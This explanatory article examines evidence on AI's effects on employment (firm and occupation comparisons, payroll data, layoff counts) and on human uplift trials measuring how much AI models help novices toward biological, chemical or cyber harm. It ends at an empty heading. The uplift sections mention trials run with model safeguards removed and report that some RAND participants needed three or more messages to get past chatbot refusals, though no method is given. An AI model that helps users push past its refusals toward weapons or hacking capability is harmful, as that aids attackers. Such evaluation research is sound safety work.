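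Suppose two groups of insurers each employ 10,000 people, and only one group adopts an AI tool. The adopters use the tool to cut prices, win customers from the other group and grow by 3%, to 10,300 people. The other group shrinks by 3%, to 9,700.

estimated effect = (+3%) − (−3%) = +6 percentage points

Total employment is still 20,000. The tool moved 300 jobs from one group to the other and created none, but comparing the two groups makes it look as if it created many. Parallel trends can still hold, since employment in the two groups might well have moved together without AI. The comparison is misleading because of interference, meaning that the adopters' AI use changed employment at the firms in the control group.

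Other patterns of interference can hide a loss:

| | Adopters | Other firms | Comparison shows | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters win customers and hire | +3% | −3% | +6 points | No change |
| Adopters win customers but need no extra staff | 0% | −3% | +3 points | −1.5% |
| All firms stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work | −3% | −3% | 0 points | −3% |

In the second row, 300 people lose their jobs to AI but the comparison shows a gain, and in the third, 600 lose their jobs but the comparison shows no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, call the part of the effect that cancels out of such comparisons the "missing intercept".

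Comparing whole occupations instead of firms picks up more of these losses, but it does not show which firms used AI. Of two prominent studies, one compares occupations and the other compares firms.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 Danish occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software development, customer support, teaching and office work. With the national statistics office, they invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2024, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed it. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, so they didn't have to rely on workers' impressions of how AI had affected their pay.

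Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use and 4% where it didn't, but those gaps existed before ChatGPT. After its release, users' earnings and hours changed by about as much as non-users', and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. That limit is adjusted for users' earnings already growing slightly faster, and without the adjustment it is about 3%. Even daily users and people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day had no detectable gain in earnings.

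To look for effects on employment, Humlum and Vestergaard compared the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with the rest. Total hours moved together, again to within 2%. Early-career employment had fallen in several of the occupations, as it had in the US, but the encouraging workplaces didn't drive the fall. The estimates rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of their staff, so encouragement can explain at most this much of the overall decline:

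0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The early-career share actually fell by about 0.6 points, so encouragement accounts for less than a quarter of it.

The comparison between workplaces is weakened by the fact that many workers used chatbots without encouragement. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily, compared with 76% and 18% where there was encouragement alone. If daily use is what changes staffing, the two kinds of workplace differ by only about 11 percentage points, so a 2% limit on the effect of encouragement implies a limit of roughly 18% on the effect of daily use (2% ÷ 0.11).

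Daily users' own records make a loss that large unlikely, but the survey reached only people working in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it missed anyone who had already lost such a job and not found another. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used the official records to follow everyone who had worked at these workplaces before chatbots arrived, including those who left. Their hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

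Humlum and Vestergaard also looked for the missing intercept, a loss shared by adopters and non-adopters. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of Danish hours and earnings, which is evidence against a large loss of this kind. Their other check is less convincing. Of the workers who didn't use chatbots, 99.5% said AI hadn't affected their earnings, but a worker can't easily tell whether their firm lost a contract because a rival used a chatbot. A general hiring freeze in expectation of AI, as in the table's third row, also remains possible, and Humlum and Vestergaard mention it as something that could explain the early-career decline.

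The records end before coding agents came into wide use. More recent French evidence from Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) follows the same pattern. Permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, yet total employment at firms that report intensive AI use doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms. Contract terminations have also fallen, so young people in exposed occupations seem to be getting fewer job offers rather than losing jobs they already have.

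### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares occupations using records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. The sample includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

One study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Its main score uses GPT-4's ratings of the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

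shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Employment of young workers exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by 6%.

The shortfall comes from fewer hires. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed. Widespread dismissals would have raised the rate of departures. Base pay hardly changed, though ADP's figure leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the highly paid office jobs that AI affects.

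The 19% is a relative shortfall, not the share of these jobs that disappeared. More than half of it comes from the 11% fall in the exposed groups' employment, and the rest comes from growth elsewhere. If exposed occupations turned away 10 of every 100 young people and less exposed occupations of the same size hired them all, the formula would give an 18% shortfall with no change in total employment. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. But less exposed occupations grew by 5% to 16% in every age group, so their 10% growth among the young looks ordinary, not like a sudden inflow of people turned away from exposed occupations.

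Workers in different occupations also tend to work for different firms. If the software companies that hire many young programmers had a bad year, exposed young workers would do badly even if AI had no effect. To address this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a regression that gives each firm its own effect in each month, so it compares more and less exposed young workers at the same firm at the same time. This cancels out any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally.

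These estimates have weakened since the first version of the paper. The table converts the published figures into percentages.

| Young workers' relative employment, within firms | August 2025 version | Data to June 2026, same rules for including firms | Data to June 2026, looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | −11% | −5% (not significant) | −7% |
| Next most exposed fifth | −10% | −12% | −11% |

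The researchers attribute the change to better methods for matching job titles to occupations and filling in missing ones. The evidence for the second group held up. But if AI drove the decline, one would expect the most exposed group to do worst. These estimates don't show that, although the margins of error are wide.

Earlier versions of the study led with a firm-adjusted decline of 13% and then 16%, while the 19% comes from the simpler comparison. By the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19%, a smaller increase than the growth by half in a year that a reader would infer from the headlines alone.

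### What else could have caused the gap?

Most occupations exposed to AI are office jobs, many require a degree, and people can do much of the work from home, so any shock to that kind of work since 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, and they tested the main alternative explanations by adding controls. The next table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

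| Control added | Gap, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Controlling for interest rates does not change the result, because the occupations that suffer most from high rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The researchers acknowledge that this control may miss what the 2022 rises did to software firms, because it is based on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods industries. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

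**Pandemic over-hiring.** Technology firms hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back, but leaving them out makes the gap only slightly smaller. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it.

**Tax rules on software.** From 2022, US firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The same exclusions help address this explanation, because a rule about software costs can't easily explain fewer young people in customer service.

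Frank and colleagues (2026) found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find an earlier decline. In their data, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost ground. By November 2022 they were roughly back where they had started, and they have since fallen about another 17 points. If the decline were only a reversal of the earlier gain, it should have stopped at the starting point.

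That is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but it doesn't show that AI is why the fall continued. Firms that hired too many people may need few new ones for years. In a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Rodgers and Kassens (2026) describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which first-time job seekers suffer most, whatever their occupation's exposure to AI. Such a market could hit exposed occupations harder because more of their workers start at 22 or later. The reply is that a similar gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree.

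Controlling for degrees halves the gap and leaves it only marginally significant. If graduates' prospects worsened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate. If a degree mainly indicates the kind of textbook knowledge that chatbots supply, the control removes part of AI's real effect. The data can't show which is true, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations, which leaves few comparable jobs.

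Researchers still disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring is explained by remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that accounting for remote work removes much of the link. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on ADP records, the link with AI exposure remained and the link with remote work shrank.

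The ADP firms may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points (interval about −5.5 to +1) in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, and a change in the survey's weighting may explain part of the difference. But ADP's sample leans towards large firms, and young people whom those firms didn't hire may have found work at smaller ones. The ADP data would then miss the gains at smaller firms, just as data on one firm can miss losses at its rivals.

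### The newest estimates

Summer 2026 was a good time to look for harm to new graduates, because AI use at work had become widespread and recent graduates' unemployment usually peaks in summer. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

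This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed in the household survey, but a comparison of occupations would show one fewer programmer. The household survey is also small, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran their analysis on it, the results for young people in particular occupations were very noisy. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

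By contrast, Goldman Sachs economists found in their December tracker that industries using more AI tend to have weaker payroll growth (outside manufacturing) and higher unemployment, a statistically significant relationship. But computing and publishing firms use AI most, and they had other reasons to slow hiring after the pandemic. Goldman's August research, quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

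Estimates of AI's effect on pay differ even in direction. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 where people used Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in more exposed occupations. The two papers measure exposure differently and cover different periods. Because those choices can reverse the sign of the estimate, neither result is strong evidence of how AI affected pay.

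### An exposure score belongs to an occupation

Suppose one insurer gives its claims clerks an AI drafting tool and another bans AI. Both groups of clerks have the same exposure score, because the score describes claims clerks in general. If both insurers stop hiring juniors, a study based on exposure counts both as evidence of AI's effect. If only the first insurer stops, the study averages its hiring cut over all claims clerks.

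A study based on occupational exposure scores estimates how occupations exposed to AI have fared compared with others since some date, usually November 2022. It can't attribute a job loss to a specific deployment, because its data don't show which tool was bought, when it was bought or who used it. Scores based on actual use, such as the share of Claude conversations that relate to an occupation, have the same limitation because they describe occupations, not individual employers.

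Using Anthropic's data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations in which people mostly have Claude do the task from those in which they use it to learn or improve their own work. Only the first kind of use was associated with falling employment among young workers, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in that use, and the association weakened steadily with age. Interest rates or a tax rule wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations also fell most in the states that use Claude most, by about 19%. But state data don't show whether the employers that lost young workers were using Claude, and states that use a lot of Claude differ from others in many ways.

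The next step would be to add each firm's own AI use to the payroll records. ADP anonymises the firms, so the researchers can't match them to outside evidence of adoption, such as job adverts. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) instead starts from firms' adoption of AI in 41 countries. Its model separates a productivity effect, which changes a firm's demand for all its workers, from changes in the tasks that each type of worker does. This design still faces the difficulties above, because firms choose when to adopt, some cut hiring before adopting AI, and adopters can take customers from other firms.

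### The reasons employers give

When a company announces layoffs and names AI as the reason, it links particular jobs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026, Fortune) reports that Goldman's economists counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count covers only the announced part of the first row in this section's first table. It leaves out hiring freezes, unfilled vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model that doesn't depend on announcements, Goldman estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026.

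Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas depend heavily on the reasons companies choose to give for job cuts. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, a record and about 40% of the month's total. In October they cited it for 1,265, the lowest figure of the year. A few large announcements can account for most of a month's total, and employers can become less inclined to give AI as the reason, so the count can fall 97% without AI tools becoming less able to replace people. "Market and economic conditions" has since become the most common explanation for the year's cuts.

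Firms have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job losses. Investors may like to hear that a company is replacing staff with software and dislike hearing that it has lost customers. Suppose the insurer's claims fall from 140 a week to 112 just as its drafting tool arrives. Eight clerks could handle the work without the tool, at 14 reports a week each, and seven can handle it with the tool, at 16 each. The company dismisses three of its ten clerks and announces that AI has made them unnecessary, although the fall in claims accounts for two of the three dismissals.

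clerks lost because of the tool = 8 − 7 = 1

Two of the three jobs would have been lost even without the tool. The announcement has some basis, because the remaining staff do rely on the tool, but it overstates the tool's effect threefold. The company could equally have blamed the fall in claims for all three losses, and a count of AI layoffs would then have missed the one the tool caused.

A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not the AI can do their work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, has argued that the money for these jobs is going to AI even where AI isn't replacing the workers. Such layoffs result from AI spending, but they aren't displacement in the sense used here, and trials of how much a tool speeds up people's work wouldn't predict them.

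Firms also have reasons to understate AI's part in job losses. Dismissing people in favour of software can anger customers and the remaining staff, whereas firms can leave a vacancy unfilled without explaining why. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. In a recession, a firm might dismiss people whose work it had automated two years earlier and truthfully say that sales were down.

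The count also leaves out what happens to people after they lose their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over suffer most and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. The payroll study found no gap for that age group, but both findings can be true. Some firms can lay off experienced staff while others hire enough of them to keep total employment steady, and those laid off may still be worse off.

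Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 from this figure to get AI's net effect on jobs would be a mistake, because the 208,000 counts announced cuts and Goldman's figure is an estimate relative to a trend. The building work also results from the AI industry's investment as a whole, so it would exist whether or not any particular insurer had bought a drafting tool.

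Companies could make their stated reasons much easier to check. The insurer could publish how many claims it handled per clerk before and after the layoffs, and whether it later hired contractors or new staff for the same work. If only some of its offices had the tool, it could also compare job cuts at those offices with cuts at offices that had the same fall in claims but not the tool. The insurer could then attribute job losses within the company to a specific deployment, though the comparison would still miss any effect on jobs at rival insurers.

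## Trials of dangerous-capability uplift

AI companies and governments also run trials to measure dangerous-capability uplift, which is how much a model would help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. As with the insurance clerks, the uplift depends on what people could have done without the AI. If a model gives an attacker an accurate answer that a search engine would have found just as quickly, the uplift is zero.

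The organisations that run these trials define uplift differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026), defines it as the extra ability, beyond what public tools provide, that a model gives a non-expert to plan or carry out an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes it as help in causing serious harm that people "couldn't have received from other sources". The research organisation RAND also counts speed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, by its researchers Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), reports separately how much faster AI made novices and technically trained people who completed a hacking challenge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the broadest definition,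 a model's real-world usefulness to any user.

If a model halves the time a professional hacker needs for a routine job, that counts as uplift under RAND's measure and the UK institute's. It doesn't count under Amazon's, which covers only non-experts and excludes hacking, and it probably doesn't count under Anthropic's.

### Uplift as a trigger for safeguards

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that ties a model's release to tests of what it could help people do. Gupta and colleagues found that these frameworks mostly count a weapons risk as serious only if the model gives non-experts expert-level instruction that lets them reliably produce and use a weapon, and the gain is large enough to matter. Frameworks also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, which calls for different trials.

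When a model crosses a threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, including classifiers that screen requests and block dangerous answers, and tighter security against theft. If a trial overstates uplift, legitimate biologists lose access to useful answers, and if it understates uplift, a company releases a dangerous model with weak protection.

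### The usual design

Researchers typically give one group an AI model and the internet, and the other group the internet alone. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so both groups work on a safe stand-in, such as a written plan, a set of biology questions or a harmless laboratory procedure. Experts who don't know which group produced the work then grade it.

The control group must work without AI, including the AI summaries that search engines now show. The AI group often gets a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which shows how much the model could help someone who got past them. A trial that leaves the safeguards on measures how much the released product helps an ordinary user.

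The first controlled studies found no significant effect. In a 2024 study, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe this as at most a mild gain. In the same year as OpenAI's study, RAND reported on 15 teams that had planned a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot from summer 2023 and some without. Experts' ratings of the plans' viability didn't differ significantly (p = 0.64). If AI had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, RAND could easily have missed a substantial effect.

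### A ratio close to the line

Anthropic's 2025 trials had more direct consequences. Anthropic reports that participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and that the AI group used Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Its table lists no such trial for six other developers, although OpenAI had run its study on an older model.

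*Claude 4*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that the control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

uplift = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic published a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, below the 2.8 it had set as the limit of acceptable risk. It judged the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it couldn't rule out the danger, and it released Opus 4 under its stricter protections, known as ASL-3. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70, which implies an average score of about 42%, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary protections.

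Caution was reasonable, because groups of this size are too small to distinguish 2.5 from 2.8. Anthropic reported each average with a margin of 13 percentage points. If that margin is the typical spread between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a margin of error for the average, the interval is wider.

The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. If the internet-only group had averaged 36% or more, no model could have reached 2.8, because that would require a score above 100%. A limit expressed as a ratio therefore gets harder to reach as web resources improve, even if people using the model get just as close to a complete plan.

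### Amazon's 527 participants

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning study on an unreleased model. They screened more than 2,000 volunteers and were left with 527 participants with little relevant training. One group planned an attack using only the internet, and a second used the model. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing how the participant had produced it.

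The researchers counted uplift as material only if both comparisons, planning from scratch and revising, showed a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale on the same measure.

| Type of weapon | AI-assisted work that experts rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

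The chemical result shows why researchers need a control group. The model's instruction was often as good as an expert's, but plans written with its help were not enough better than the control group's to count as material uplift. A test of the model alone would have shown only the quality of its instruction.

The revision result is only a before-and-after comparison, because nobody revised a plan without AI. Some of the improvement could come from having a second day, but the rule also required a gain in planning from scratch, which the study measured against a control group. Requiring both gains reduces false alarms but misses more real uplift.

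Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had raised the radiological scores, updated its content filters, and repeated the tests before release, in line with its safety framework. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds. But the experts' scores for likely success are forecasts, because nobody carried out the plans they judged.

### Novices at a keyboard

Trials that ask novices to answer difficult questions find large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little biology training eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several leading models from 2025, which raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

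The paper's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold.

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On questions about solving practical virology problems, for example, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without AI 5%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues. Ten people did most of the written question sets, alternating between AI and no AI on successive tasks, so those results depend on a small number of novices.

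The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and the novices using them scored 25%. The novices seem to have lost some of the benefit by overruling good answers or asking poor questions. In the one exercise where AI didn't help, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the main advantage AI would have had, which was finding the relevant literature.

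The UK AI Security Institute found a similar result for written laboratory instructions. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people using only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean 54% with AI, or 2.7 times the success rate. If half had succeeded, it would mean 82%, or 1.6 times the rate.

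### Ten novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI also improves practical skill. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology attempted the same common, safe procedure over three days. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

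Three of the five participants with AI completed the task on the first attempt, against one of the five without. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three successes in the control group, but the individual results it describes add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap by enabling some of the control group to succeed. The researchers regard the study as a pilot and argue for detailed observation instead of formal significance tests, a position others in the field dispute.

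### The 153-person trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study team recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team gave them goals, safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions for the tasks.

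The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. For the internet group, the researchers blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, and only four people later admitted to using AI occasionally. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The researchers published their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

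The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four did in the AI group and five in the internet group.

| | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the sequence, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit. The interval runs from a completion rate one quarter of the internet group's to one 2.6 times as high, or about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, and with only nine successes in total, the trial had little power to detect an effect.

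The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, which is a significant difference. Dropping people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12.

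The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, more people had finished in the AI group than in the comparison group. Anyone who reached a late step was also counted at the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. After seeing the results, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. With it, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62.

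*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair conclusion for these novices and these models. A determined attacker could study at home, work for longer than eight weeks or recruit someone with training, all of which the trial excluded. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less. GPT-5 became available to the AI group only in the last weeks, so the result mostly reflects models released by June 2025.

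### Why written tests and bench work diverge

Some of the contrast between "four times more accurate" and "no significant difference" comes from the way researchers express the results.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions answered correctly (Zhang and colleagues) | about 17% | about 5% | +12 points | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| People who grew cells successfully (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points | 1.2 | 1.8 |
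| People who completed the central tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.8 | 0.8 |

AI raised the success rate for growing cells by about as many percentage points as for answering questions, although the laboratory estimate is far less certain. The ratio of success with AI to success without it is much larger for the questions because almost nobody could answer them without AI. The full laboratory sequence does differ from the questions, because few people could complete it without AI either, yet AI didn't visibly help.

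Hong and colleagues suggest that one cause is tacit knowledge. People learn much laboratory skill by watching and practising, and text conveys it badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the Los Alamos study, an early version of the AI with voice and vision kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. An error like that can stop a novice at the bench, though it would not lower a score on a written exam.

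Novices are also poor judges of advice. Experts usually write benchmark questions, using precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In one of the trial's tasks, models often recommended the wrong components. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group came to think the AI was helping them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

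A novice can also improve on most steps of a procedure without becoming more likely to complete it. Suppose a task has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each, which gives about an 8% chance of completing all five. If AI raises the chance to 80% on four of the steps but lowers it to 20% on the fifth, because the novice follows confident but wrong advice, the chance of finishing is still about 8%. A written test of the first four steps would show a large improvement.

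Some researchers think that laboratory trials make AI look too harmless. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that people overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and that newer models can guide a user accurately through laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It hasn't published a comparison with a control group, so this isn't an estimate of uplift. In Hong's trial, heavier users did no better. Neither result shows the effect of using AI more, because participants chose how much to use it.

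Written tests are becoming less useful as a warning. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reported that AI systems were approaching perfect scores on most published multiple-choice biorisk tests. Once every new model gets nearly everything right, a company can't use the test to tell whether the latest one is more dangerous than the last.

### Biology trials with newer models

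Anthropic has since moved to harder tasks. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a detailed report on the new model, includes two human uplift trials. In the first, participants wrote instructions for a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted the critical failures. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for those using the later Opus 4.6. None produced a complete set of instructions. In the second, participants wrote plans for a biological catastrophe, and graders found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

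Comparing a model with its predecessors rather than with the internet shows only how much danger the new release adds to what people can already get. A series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single step looking alarming. The later Opus model did worse than the earlier one, which suggests that scores in such trials vary a good deal by chance, or that newer models don't always help more.

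For its most capable models, Anthropic now asks whether they could replace the top human experts needed to create novel biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that the company thinks Mythos 5.1 still makes too many hard-to-catch mistakes to qualify. Anthropic wasn't very confident in this judgment and applied heavy biological safeguards anyway. The outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination* criticised the automated tests behind the decision. It estimated that the human experts in one test had two to ten times the model's resources, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

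These tests compare the AI with experts, so they measure what the AI can do alone, not what a person gains from using it. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial using the models of late 2026, so the best evidence on practical skill comes from tools more than a year old.

### Hacking with a chatbot

In cybersecurity, researchers can run tests much closer to the real harm, because they can build a vulnerable network and let people attack it. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 people and gave half of them chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges leading from first contact with a target to full success.

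Most estimates of uplift were too small or too noisy to be statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the two harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and the technical group was 1.4 times faster. The times in the early Copilot trial also covered only people who finished.

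Novices' gains were concentrated in the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because the AI seems to have given people enough basic skill or motivation to get started.

Unlike Hong's trial, this one left the models' safeguards in place. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get past one. So the trial measured the help a novice would get from the chatbots as sold, and would probably have found more uplift without the refusals.

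Another comparison found the opposite pattern in who gains most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. Experienced teams with agents outperformed experienced teams without them, while less skilled teams did worse with agents. But the contest didn't assign AI at random, and Hack The Box, which published the results, runs such contests as a business. RAND's randomized comparison is better evidence about novices, though it tested chatbots, not agents.

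### When the agent does the work

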